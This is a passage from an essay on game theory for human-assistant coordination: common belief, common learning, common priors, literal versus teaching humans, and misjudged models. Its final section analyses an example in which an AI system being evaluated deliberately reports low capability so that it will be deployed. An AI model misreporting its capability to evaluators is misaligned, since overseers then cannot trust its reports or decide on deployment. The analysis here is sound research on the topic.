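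An agent that doesn't know the principal's strategy can form a wrong first-order belief. In the office-supplies game, a robot that sees two staples and doesn't realise that the principal is teaching puts the mean of $\theta$ at 0.25 when it should be 0.223. A principal who knows about this error can still calculate the robot's belief, so her second-order belief can be correct even when the robot's first-order belief is wrong.

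### Belief that is almost common

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's near-certainty uses a threshold $p$. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined the general notion, common $p$-belief, in 1989, and Cripps (2024), in *Common Identification and Common Learning*, restates it. Let $B^p(E)$ be the set of states in which every player gives the event $E$ a probability of at least $p$. The event is common $p$-belief in the states

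$$C^p(E) = B^p(E) \cap B^p(B^p(E)) \cap B^p(B^p(B^p(E))) \cap \cdots$$

We can check for common $p$-belief without going through the levels one by one. An event is $p$-evident if, whenever it happens, every player gives it a probability of at least $p$. Monderer and Samet proved that $E$ is common $p$-belief exactly when some $p$-evident event occurs that implies every player gives $E$ a probability of at least $p$.

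After Rosa has publicly chosen the slow train four times, the assistant gives probability 0.991 to the event that she wants to save money. If she does want to save money, she gives it probability 1. The event is therefore 0.991-evident, so whenever it is true, it is common 0.991-belief. If she actually wants to save time and chose the slow train by mistake all four times, the assistant is just as confident that she wants to save money, but she knows that she doesn't, so they don't share the belief.

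Suppose the assistant starts at even odds between Rosa wanting to save money and wanting to save time. If she wants to save money, she sends it a private note, which has a 5% chance of being lost. If she wants to save time, she sends nothing. When the note arrives, the assistant is certain of her objective, and Rosa assigns probability 0.95 to its having arrived. The event "she wants to save money and the note arrived" is therefore 0.95-evident, and her objective is common 0.95-belief. It is not common 0.96-belief. Both players assign the objective itself a probability above 0.96, but Rosa assigns only 0.95 to the assistant's doing so, so the condition fails at the second level. If the note is lost, the assistant assigns "save money" a probability of only $0.05/1.05$, or about 0.05.

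### Messages about messages

Rosa might ask for a confirmation, and the assistant might want its confirmation confirmed. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows what can go wrong. As Steiner and Stewart (2010) describe it in *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning*, one player observes a parameter and sends a message about it, the other confirms, and so on. At each step, there is a small fixed chance that communication ends.

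Their own paper contains an investment game that fits this exchange. Two players each decide whether to invest. In the good state, each earns 0.4 if both invest, and a lone investor loses 0.6. In the bad state, anyone who invests loses 0.6. Investing is therefore worthwhile only for a player who assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to the state being good *and* the other player investing. Suppose the two states are equally likely and each message gets lost with probability 0.01. The first player sends a message only in the good state.

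1. In the bad state, the first player doesn't invest.
2. A second player who has heard nothing gives the bad state $1/1.01$, or 0.99, and doesn't invest.
3. A first player who has sent a message but got no reply considers two explanations. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the reply did, with probability $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The first explanation has a probability of $0.01/0.0199$, about 0.503. In that case the second player has heard nothing and won't invest. The chance of joint investment is at most 0.497, which is below 0.6.
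4. A second player whose reply got no answer does the same calculation and gets the same result.

The same argument applies however many messages get through, so the players never invest, even though in the good state 99 messages get through on average and each adds a level of knowledge. The good state never becomes common $p$-belief for any $p$ of 0.503 or more. A single note with the same loss rate and no confirmation would have made it common 0.99-belief. Steiner and Stewart note that, in general, beliefs approach common knowledge as losses become rare if the number of messages is fixed, but not if it is unlimited.

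The main result of "Communication, Timing, and Common Learning" is that undated messages with uncertain delays can prevent common knowledge. Suppose Rosa knows her objective from the start, and her assistant has a one in ten chance of discovering it each day. If the two never communicate, then after a few months Rosa is nearly sure that the assistant has found out, and the objective becomes almost common knowledge. Suppose instead that the assistant sends her a single undated notice when it finds out, which arrives one or two days later with equal probability. The objective then never becomes almost common knowledge, even though the notice always arrives.

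When Rosa receives the notice, she assigns probability 0.47 to the assistant having found out her objective only yesterday. An assistant that found out yesterday assigns probability 0.5 to the notice taking two days, in which case Rosa doesn't have it yet. If Rosa has no notice, she thinks the assistant has probably not found out at all. The same reasoning applies to earlier dates, with more links in the chain, so her objective is never common $p$-belief for any $p$ above 0.53, however many years pass. Writing the date in the notice solves the problem. Steiner and Stewart prove that dated messages preserve common learning as long as the communication is certain to end at some point.

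### Private evidence that keeps arriving

The note and the notice were single events, but shared certainty is easier to reach if private evidence keeps coming. Suppose the assistant gets a reading every evening from Rosa's browsing that she can't see, and each reading has an 80 per cent chance of pointing to her real objective. If she wants to save money, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least 12 of the first 20 readings point that way. If they do, an assistant that started from even odds is more than 99.6 per cent sure of her objective. Rosa can calculate the 99 per cent chance herself. The event "she wants to save money and at least 12 readings point that way" is therefore 0.99-evident, and her objective is common 0.99-belief.

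This was easy because Rosa knows her own objective. It is harder when both parties are learning, as when two assistants watch her in different apps and have to coordinate. Each may be certain of her objective but think that the other has seen misleading evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that this problem disappears in two extreme cases. If all evidence is public, individual learning is common learning. If the two assistants' evidence is independent given the objective, what one sees reveals nothing about whether the other's evidence was misleading.

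The general theorem, from *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008), covers the cases in between. Two agents receive private signals about an unknown parameter. The signals are independent from one period to the next but may be correlated between the agents. If each agent's set of possible signals is finite and each agent learns the parameter, its true value becomes approximate common knowledge.

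The proof depends on a contraction: when a learner's record is close to the frequencies expected in the state, she expects the other learner's record to be closer still. Cripps later gave a numerical example. In one state, each learner sees a 0 or a 1 equally often, and the two signals match three times in four. If one learner has seen zeros 60 per cent of the time, 10 points above the expected share, she expects the other's share of zeros to be $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$, only 5 points above it. With enough data, the event that both records are close to the expected frequencies becomes $p$-evident for any $p$ below 1.

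With infinitely many possible signals, this property can fail, and Cripps and colleagues give an example in which common learning fails too. To see how the contraction is lost, suppose the daily signals resemble the mail game. Each signal is a whole number with no upper limit, and the second learner's number always equals the first's or is one lower. Suppose the first learner has seen 90 too often, by one per cent of days, and 50 too rarely, by the same amount. He then expects the second learner to have seen 89 and 90 too often, by one per cent of days in total, and 49 and 50 too rarely, by the same total. The discrepancy has moved slightly but hasn't shrunk. If the list of numbers were finite, repeating the calculation enough times would make the surplus and the shortfall overlap and partly cancel. On an endless list they can be any distance apart, so no fixed number of repetitions is always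 enough.

The independence over time matters too. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* gives a counterexample in which extremely simple dependence between periods prevents common learning. Steiner and Stewart's notice prevents it in the same way, because whether the notice arrives today depends on what the assistant learned earlier. But dependence doesn't always prevent common learning. In the game studied in *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (2018), players also see each other's past actions, and common learning occurs whatever strategies they use.

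Cripps also asks what becomes common when the learners can't distinguish every state. Suppose Rosa may want to save money, avoid tunnels, enjoy the scenery or save time. Assistant A can't tell money from tunnels, and assistant B can't tell money from scenery. If she wants to avoid tunnels, B works this out, and A narrows it down to money or tunnels. Both know that she doesn't want scenery. But A thinks she may want to save money, in which case B would still consider scenery possible, so all that becomes common is that she doesn't want to save time.

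It can be common knowledge in a group which action seems best, even when that action is a mistake. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) describes a population in which each person has a private signal that is right with probability 2/3. A small senate pools its signals, and everyone else sees what it decides. With three senators, the majority is wrong 26 per cent of the time, which is still better than any individual's signal, so everybody follows the senate. Its choice becomes common knowledge, and the chance of error stays at 26 per cent however large the population grows.

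### Which decisions a small doubt can upset

The mail game's players fail because each needs a probability of 0.6 before acting. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, turn this into a general test. Let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ must give to the others' playing their part before playing along is best. If these thresholds add up to less than 1, then as an event becomes nearly certain, it also becomes nearly certain that the event is common belief at those thresholds, whatever information the players have. If they add up to 1 or more, as the mail game's do at 1.2, an event can have a probability as close to 1 as one likes and still never be common belief at those thresholds.

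Kajii and Morris do not discuss assistance games, but the sum is easy to work out for one. Suppose a journey needs two tickets. The assistant has to buy one and Rosa the other. Both tickets together are worth 1 and no tickets 0. The assistant's ticket alone is worth $-a$ and Rosa's alone $-b$. Both players receive the same payoff. If the assistant gives probability $x$ to Rosa's buying hers, it should buy when

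$$x - (1-x)\,a \;\ge\; -x\,b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad x \ge \frac{a}{1+a+b}$$

By the same reasoning, Rosa's threshold is $b/(1+a+b)$. The two thresholds add up to $(a+b)/(1+a+b)$, which is always less than 1. If a lone ticket costs 0.6, each threshold is 0.27, well below the mail game's 0.497. The threshold is lower than the investors' 0.6 because in a team, a player who holds back while the other buys also suffers the loss.

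So at least in this simple case, shared payoffs protect good coordination against small doubts about what the other player knows. But buying nothing is also an equilibrium, and the players can't learn from the theorem which one they are in. The protection also depends on Rosa believing that the payoffs are shared, and she no longer believes this if she suspects the assistant of earning a commission.

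Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, ask when two descriptions of what players believe lead to similar equilibrium outcomes in every game. The answer is that it must be very probable, under both descriptions, that the players have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs are close. They also identify cases in which the distant levels of the hierarchy need no special attention, such as independent types, perfectly correlated types, or a fixed finite list of possible situations. An assistant that exchanges at most three messages with its user therefore avoids the mail game's difficulty, and one that goes on confirming without limit may not. (Older work had defined closeness in two different ways. Kambhampati (2025), in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*, proves that they amount to the same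 thing.)

Small departures from common knowledge can also help. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, describe two players with identical payoffs who should choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which has occurred, so their average payoff is 1/2 whatever they do. Morris and Ui then add a rare third state and private information like that in the mail game. Each player's belief about the two main states hardly changes, but the private information correlates their choices so well that the average payoff approaches 1.

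### The dispute over common priors

Much of this section assumes a common prior, an assumption game theorists have argued over for decades. Harsanyi introduced it along with his model of player types. Aumann defended it, arguing that people who have had exactly the same information have no reason to hold different beliefs.

In 1976 Aumann showed that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. The first person's probability for the original event is $r$ whatever she has observed within this smallest event, so the prior probability of the original event, conditional on the smallest one, is also $r$. The second person's probability is $s$ throughout, so the same conditional probability is $s$, and therefore $r = s$. Rosa's certainty and the assistant's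 0.63 can coexist only because her certainty is not common knowledge.

Stephen Morris objected to the common prior assumption in 1995, arguing that the theory of rational choice no more requires people to start from the same probabilities than to have the same tastes. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence of the assumption purely formal and proposes basing it on players reasoning in similar ways. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that equilibria exist in a broad class of these games even when players don't share a prior.

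Faruk Gul's more basic objection is that a prior belongs to a time before anyone had private information, and often there was no such time. There was never a time when Rosa didn't know her objective and was waiting for chance to draw one. The other states in the model serve only to describe what people believe now, so Gul asked what it could mean to accept a common prior over them.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answer him with his own example, which also fits an assistance game. Rosa knows whether she wants to save money. The assistant doesn't, and assigns a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5 to her wanting to. Whatever her objective, Rosa considers the two probabilities equally likely. All this is common knowledge.

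No common prior can produce these beliefs. Let $x$ be the prior probability that she wants to save money and the assistant gives this probability 0.4. Since she gives even odds to the assistant being at 0.4 or 0.5, $x$ is also the prior probability that she wants to save money and the assistant is at 0.5. Let $y$ be the corresponding probability for her not wanting to save money. Then $x/(x+y)$ must equal both 0.4 and 0.5.

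Feinberg's result implies that both would then accept some bet, and they can do so in the present, with no need to imagine an earlier stage. Consider a ticket that pays as follows:

| | Assistant at 0.4 | Assistant at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa wants to save money | 0 | 0.22 |
| Rosa doesn't | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Rosa values the ticket at 0.11 whatever her objective is, and the assistant values it at 0.12 whichever figure it holds. Both know this, so they openly disagree about what the ticket is worth. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, for two people, a weak form of the common prior, defined at the actual state, holds exactly when they have no such open disagreement about any aspect of their beliefs.

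A common prior in the weak sense can exist even when someone is wrong. In their example, one person misspells Harsanyi's name and believes that everyone agrees on the spelling, while the other knows better. They have a common prior in the weak sense because the misspeller believes there is no disagreement and the other person knows what the misspeller believes. The stronger form also requires that nobody is wrong, that everyone believes nobody is wrong, that everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

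I think the critics are right that rationality alone doesn't produce a common prior, but an engineered agent doesn't need it to. The public-record argument works with any prior that both sides know. The common-prior assumption matters more when evidence is private, because Rosa then also has to assign correct probabilities to what the assistant has seen.

### What more evidence can repair

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions merge under certain conditions. Suppose two people update on the same growing record, and every event with positive probability for the first also has positive probability for the second (absolute continuity). The first person is then certain that the second's forecasts of everything still to come will approach her own. In Rosa's case, the two are the actual assistant and the assistant as she imagines it. The gap between 0.80 and 0.63 closed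 within a few tickets because both gave each objective a positive prior.

If the actual assistant gave "save money" a prior of zero, the gap might never close. The condition can also fail less obviously. Suppose the assistant considers every rate of slow trains from 0 to 1 equally likely, but Rosa believes it knows the rate is exactly 0.8. She then expects the assistant to be certain that the long-run share of slow trains will be exactly 0.8, while the real assistant will always give that event probability zero. Their forecasts for the next trip still converge. After 80 slow trains in 100, the assistant predicts another with probability $81/102$, or 0.794.

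Merging also brings agreement only about what can appear in the record. On Rosa's home line, she would buy the same tickets whether she wanted to save money or avoid tunnels. If the assistant starts with nine-to-one odds on saving money, and Rosa imagines it starting with nine-to-one odds on avoiding tunnels, the real and imagined assistants will always predict the same tickets but never agree about her objective.

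Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that disagreement can also last when the parties are unsure how to read the evidence, even if that uncertainty is very small. Suppose the assistant has a probability density $f_m$ for the rate at which a money-saver takes the slow train and $f_t$ for a time-saver. If the observed share settles at $\rho$, its odds on money approach

$$\frac{P_0(\text{money})}{P_0(\text{time})}\times\frac{f_m(\rho)}{f_t(\rho)}$$

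If both densities are positive at $\rho$, this is a finite number, so the assistant never becomes certain.

Suppose the assistant starts at even odds on whether Rosa is a money-saver or a time-saver. It gives 99 per cent probability to a money-saver taking slow trains at a rate between 0.75 and 0.85, and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly from 0 to 1. For a time-saver, it gives 96 per cent to a rate between 0.15 and 0.25 and spreads the other 4 per cent in the same way. Rosa imagines an assistant that spreads 4 per cent for a money-saver and 1 per cent for a time-saver. If the share of slow trains settles at 0.8, the real assistant's probability that she is a money-saver ends at 0.996 and the imagined one's at 0.999, a negligible difference. If the share settles at 0.6, the probabilities end at 0.2 and 0.8. After the same endless record, the real assistant has become more confident that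 Rosa is a time-saver, while the imagined one has become more confident that she is a money-saver.

Playing the game many times doesn't necessarily help either. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine argued in 2004 that learning requires quite restrictive assumptions to lead to a Nash equilibrium among players whose priors differ. If players get good enough feedback to learn each other's strategies, they will usually also learn how often each type of player occurs, and then their priors no longer differ. With poorer feedback, they may stay wrong about both. An assistant could learn such frequencies from a million users, but not from Rosa alone, since her objective is a single draw.

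### What agreement costs

The parties could also try to reach agreement by talking. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long this would take for capable agents and people. The bounds discussed here come from the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026). There are $N$ participants, $M$ objectives and up to $D$ possible states of the world for each objective. The participants agree if, with probability above $1-\delta$, their expected values for each objective lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. They need no common prior, but what each could know in each state is common knowledge. The basic model excludes strategic misreporting.

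Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

For a method of his own, he proves that the number of messages grows no faster than

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The term with $D$ comes from constructing a common prior, so it drops out when participants already have one. For a natural class of methods that first construct a common prior, he shows that a term of about $MN^2D\nu$ is unavoidable in the worst case, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. If one prior assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to two possibilities and the other assigns 0.5 to each, $\nu$ is 0.4.

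Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The general lower bound gives only limited support for this. Even an assistant that believes everything Rosa says has to receive $M$ numbers accurate to within $\varepsilon$. For 100 objectives and an accuracy of one hundredth, that takes about 664 bits, less than two lines of text. The amount of communication becomes a serious problem when $M$ or $D$ is huge. $D$ can easily be huge, since twenty yes-or-no features produce a million states.

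Limited computing power makes agreement far harder to reach. Nayebi considers agents that can only estimate each other's expectations by sampling and must be hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians. For two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, his bound on the number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, and a better method might need far fewer steps. He also gives a lower bound for sampling. If two agents' priors differ only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. Because uniform sampling will mostly miss the situations that matter most for safety, he recommends concentrating oversight on them.

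## What happens when person and machine misjudge each other

Rosa can calculate what her assistant believes only if she knows how it interprets her choices, and it can interpret them correctly only if it correctly assumes why she makes them. The assistant may take a ticket she bought simply because it suits her for a hint, or miss the hint when she chooses a ticket to give one.

### Acting and teaching

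In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she simply acts well by her own objective, and pedagogic if she acts to teach that objective to a literal robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, while a pedagogic robot, which other researchers call "pragmatic", assumes that she is teaching.

In their example, a person shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot now gives probability 2/3 to grass being forbidden, while a pedagogic robot is practically certain of it.

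With three options, the two readings can point to different objectives. Suppose a coach runs on Rosa's route at the same price as the slow train. She may care only about price, want a low price but no coaches because they make her ill, or want speed. The assistant initially gives these objectives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A literal Rosa picks the option that suits her best 80 times in 100 and each of the others 10 times. If two options tie for best, she picks each of those 45 times. A teaching Rosa is just as reliable in picking the ticket that would make a literal assistant most confident of her real objective.

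| Rosa's objective | Literal: slow train, coach, fast train | Teaching: slow train, coach, fast train |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 45%, 45%, 10% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| Low price, no coaches | 80%, 10%, 10% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Speed | 10%, 10%, 80% | 10%, 10%, 80% |

Only the first row differs. If Rosa is teaching and cares only about price, she takes the coach, because someone who avoids coaches would hardly ever take one.

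Rosa buys a ticket for the slow train. A literal assistant weighs the three objectives as

$$0.7 \times 0.45 \;:\; 0.2 \times 0.8 \;:\; 0.1 \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.315 : 0.16 : 0.01$$

and gives "lowest price" 65 per cent and "no coaches" 33 per cent. A pedagogic assistant replaces the 0.45 with 0.1, because a price-minded teacher would have taken the coach. Its weights are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.01, so it gives "lowest price" 29 per cent and "no coaches" 67 per cent. After the same ticket, one assistant is willing to put her on a coach and the other isn't.

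### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two mismatches is never worse than the other. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that person and robot share when she behaves as $H$ and it behaves as $R$. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and the pedagogic person, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the robots that respond best to each of them. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \;\le\; U(H_0,R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1,R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1,R_1)$$

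The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, and the last because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. The middle one holds because, by definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as she would by acting literally. So in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The person need not teach perfectly, but the middle inequality fails if her hints confuse a literal robot and leave her worse off than acting literally.

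In Rosa's case, suppose the payoff is 1 if the assistant names her objective correctly after one ticket and 0 otherwise. The assistant succeeds 80 per cent of the time when Rosa teaches and it is pedagogic, 71 per cent when it is literal, whether Rosa teaches or is literal herself, and 55.5 per cent when Rosa is literal and it is pedagogic. Teaching doesn't help here when the assistant is literal, because a literal assistant concludes "lowest price" from either the slow train or the coach.

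More tickets widen the difference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a model of a person robust to a different kind of behaviour if a learner using it still arrives at an equivalent reward. By that standard, the literal reading is robust to teaching in this example. If Rosa cares only about price, the literal assistant's log-odds for "lowest price" against "no coaches" rise by about 1.15 per ticket when she teaches and by only 0.42 when she doesn't.

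The pedagogic reading can fail if Rosa is literal, meaning that she chooses tickets without trying to teach the assistant. Suppose she cares only about price. If she takes the slow train and the coach equally often, the evidence from each slow train ticket cancels the evidence from a coach ticket, and the assistant's belief keeps fluctuating without settling, as Berk's theorem allows. If she happens to take the slow train 47 per cent of the time and the coach 43 per cent, the assistant becomes 99 per cent sure, wrongly, that she avoids coaches after about 70 tickets.

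### What people did in the experiments

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for its own points. The other group was told that a learner would watch the demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The teaching group visited more of the safe colours and often walked in loops over safe tiles.

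The researchers then had a literal and a pedagogic robot infer the reward function from these demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. According to the theorem, the best pairing should be a pedagogic robot with people who are trying to teach. With those people, however, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly so. When Milli and Dragan simulated the teachers from their own model, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected, so the problem was the difference between real teachers and the model.

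Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated a group with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this fall is too small to explain the result with real people. They conclude that people also depart from the model in other ways, which reduce the literal robot's accuracy less.

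A year earlier, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) had studied mismatches in simulation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main contribution was a much faster way to solve assistance games, which they used on a cooking task. The robot doesn't know which dish the person wants, such as a sandwich or tomato soup. In every round, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and they score only if they end up with the right dish.

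Suppose there are two recipes, soup and a sandwich, and the robot starts with meat. In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread, the natural choice for a sandwich, would be ambiguous because soup needs bread too. The robot knows that a person who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so if the person waits, it infers that they want a sandwich.

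With four recipes and three ingredients, they paired each kind of simulated person with robots trained to expect each kind. The figures are the share of trials that produced the right dish:

| Person's actual behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal person | Robot expects a noisy literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
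| Teaches, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The score is lowest when a noisy literal person teaches a robot that expects a rational teacher, which fits Milli and Dragan's theorem. In the third row, the robot with the wrong model scores 0.74 and the robot with the right model scores 0.70. A correct model can't do worse on average, so gaps of this size are probably due to chance.

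The person's behaviour matters far more than the robot's expectation. The average ranges from 0.41 to 0.94 depending on how the person behaves (rows), but only from 0.66 to 0.77 depending on what the robot expects (columns).

Malik and colleagues also ran what they call a very preliminary study with 12 people, who each cooked with two virtual robots. They told the participants which robot expected to be taught and which would only observe. With five possible recipes, the human-robot teams did significantly better when the robot expected teaching. With fewer recipes, they did about equally well with either robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, and many said they had behaved in much the same way with both. Since the participants knew what each robot expected, the study can't show what happens when people don't know.

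### Later evidence and an objection

In simulations, teaching continued to work better when both sides expected it. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), artificial teachers had to recognise their own goals from their own demonstrations. Naive teachers succeeded 82 per cent of the time and pedagogic teachers succeeded every time. A pedagogic teacher with a learner that expected teaching reached full success twice as fast as a naive teacher with a literal learner. These were matched pairs of programs, so the result isn't evidence about what happens when a machine misjudges a person.

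*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses Milli and Dragan's finding alongside a result by Skalse and Abate about noise. A learner that assumes noisy rationality tolerates quite a range of errors in that assumption, but one that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. A learner that interprets behaviour literally is therefore safer if it also allows for mistakes.

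Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that the pedagogic reading gives people more control, whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. This can be checked in their block-building example, where a literal robot with a prior of 0.3 for the first shape always builds the second, so it is right 70 per cent of the time. The pedagogic robot treats a block on the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. It is always right with people who teach. If people are instead literal and perfectly rational, it is right for everyone who wants the first shape but for only half of those who want the second, because they find the side as good as the top. Overall, it is then right 65 per cent of the time.

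The ranking is again the one Milli and Dragan proved, but the losses are very uneven. A robot that expects teaching where there is none loses 5 points, while one that misses teaching where it exists loses 30. The literal robot also fails everyone who wants the first shape, and none of them can do anything about it. I think the objection is therefore right about control in this example. But the example has two moves, two goals and a clear convention linking them, and the grid experiments suggest that real teaching is messier.

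### When the person is wrong about the machine

The person can also be wrong about what the machine knows or can do. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that there may then be no reward function that gives her what she expects. Suppose she wants a robot to reach a certain place by using switches, and the switches do the opposite of what she thinks. Every reward function that looks right to her sends the robot somewhere else, so learning the one she has in mind more accurately would not help.

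A learner can cause such mistakes itself. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) describes how confusing feedback from a learner can mislead the teacher about what the learner knows or how it learns, which makes her teaching harder. Second-order theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe about one's own beliefs.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, gave a learner this ability and tested it with people. The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a secret rule. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values each. A rule might put red cards in the first bin and blue cards in the second, with green cards allowed in either. There are 24 possible rules. After each card, the learner comments on what it has learned, and the teacher ends the session when she thinks it has learned the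 rule.

The learner allows for two biases in its teacher. People tend to show cards that resemble the rule, such as more red and blue ones, and neglect cards that would rule out other rules. They also expect the learner's comments to be about the rule they have in mind. The learner keeps several models of the teacher, with and without these biases, and gives more weight to those that better predict which cards she shows. When it detects a gap between what it knows and what she probably thinks it knows, it tells her. For instance, it might say that she seems to be teaching it a rule about shape, but that fill is still possible. Otherwise it only states how sure it is of some feature of the rule.

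The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30. Each participant taught three learners, the one with second-order beliefs and two without. To keep the comparison fair, both simpler learners sometimes made two statements at once. One did so whenever the second-order model would have spoken up, and the other at random moments.

The main measure was how much the learner could learn from each card, as a share of what it could have learned from the best available card. After two-statement comments, teachers chose significantly better cards for the second-order learner than for either other learner. Callaghan and colleagues don't report effect sizes, but dividing their $t$ values of 3.3 and 3.2 by the square root of 30 gives about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person difference. After single statements, which had the same form for all three learners, the advantage over the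 randomly timed learner was about 0.7 standard deviations.

Other benefits were smaller. Teachers rated this learner's comments 3.62 for usefulness, against 3.14 for each of the other two. They needed fewer cards with it than with the simpler learner that spoke at the same moments, but the overall test across the three learners was not significant ($p < 0.082$). The researchers found no difference in the time taken or in the number of cards that teachers placed after the learner had already learned the rule. Teachers felt no more confident about what the learner had learned, and many couldn't tell the three learners apart.

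The task was simple and the model covered only two biases. The study measured the teachers' cards, which does not show whether the learner had estimated their beliefs correctly. In simulation, where the truth was known, the learner ended up assigning 90 to 99 per cent probability to the correct model of the teacher.

### Two players in different games

A person and a machine may even disagree about which game they are playing. Game theorists often use multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), graphs that show what each player observes, decides and gains. The usual version assumes that everyone knows the diagram. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and with it the common prior. In its model, each possible view consists of a diagram and, for every player, a probability distribution over the possible views. Because these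 distributions refer back to the list of views, a short list can encode an endless belief hierarchy, as types do.

Their example is an AI system under evaluation, whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system sees its own capability and reports either "high" or "low", and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 if it is not.

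The system is actually in an honesty test. The human can see its true capability and gets 1 for deploying a system that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that didn't, and 0 for deploying nothing. The system thinks it is in a capability test, in which the human sees only the report and gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a strong one. It also thinks this is common knowledge.

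| Level | Which test it is |
|---|---|
| The real situation | Honesty |
| What the human believes | Honesty |
| What the system believes | Capability |
| What the human believes the system believes | Capability |
| What the system believes the human believes | Capability |
| What the human believes the system believes the human believes | Capability |

The human's beliefs are correct at every level, including those about the system's mistake. Every chain of beliefs that includes the system's beliefs ends in the capability test.

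No common prior fits these beliefs. Under a common prior, the prior probability of the honesty test would be an average of the probabilities the system gives it in the two views. Both are zero, so the prior would also be zero, and the human could not have come to believe in the honesty test.

Given its beliefs, the system's best plan is always to report "low". In the capability test, a human who learns nothing from the report expects $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ from deploying, so the system expects to be deployed. In the real test, the human deploys the system when its capability is low and rejects it when its capability is high. The system averages 0.8 instead of the 1 it would have got by reporting honestly, and the human averages 0.9 instead of 1.

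This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of either test. In the real one, the system would do better to be honest, and in the imagined one, the human can't check the report. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their combined model has Nash equilibria under standard conditions, but they doubt that these describe rational players. A Nash equilibrium requires the human to respond well only in situations the human considers possible. The human gives the capability test probability zero, so in equilibrium the human's strategy for that test can be anything, even a coin toss. But the capability test is the only one the system considers possible. In such an equilibrium, the system would have to expect, for no reason, that a human it believes to be rational will act randomly.

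One proposal is to cut the hierarchy off at a finite depth and work upwards. Suppose that, at the bottom, the system believes the human expects truthful reports. In the capability test, such a human deploys after "low" and not after "high", so the system always reports "low". The real human foresees this and deploys only when the report is true.

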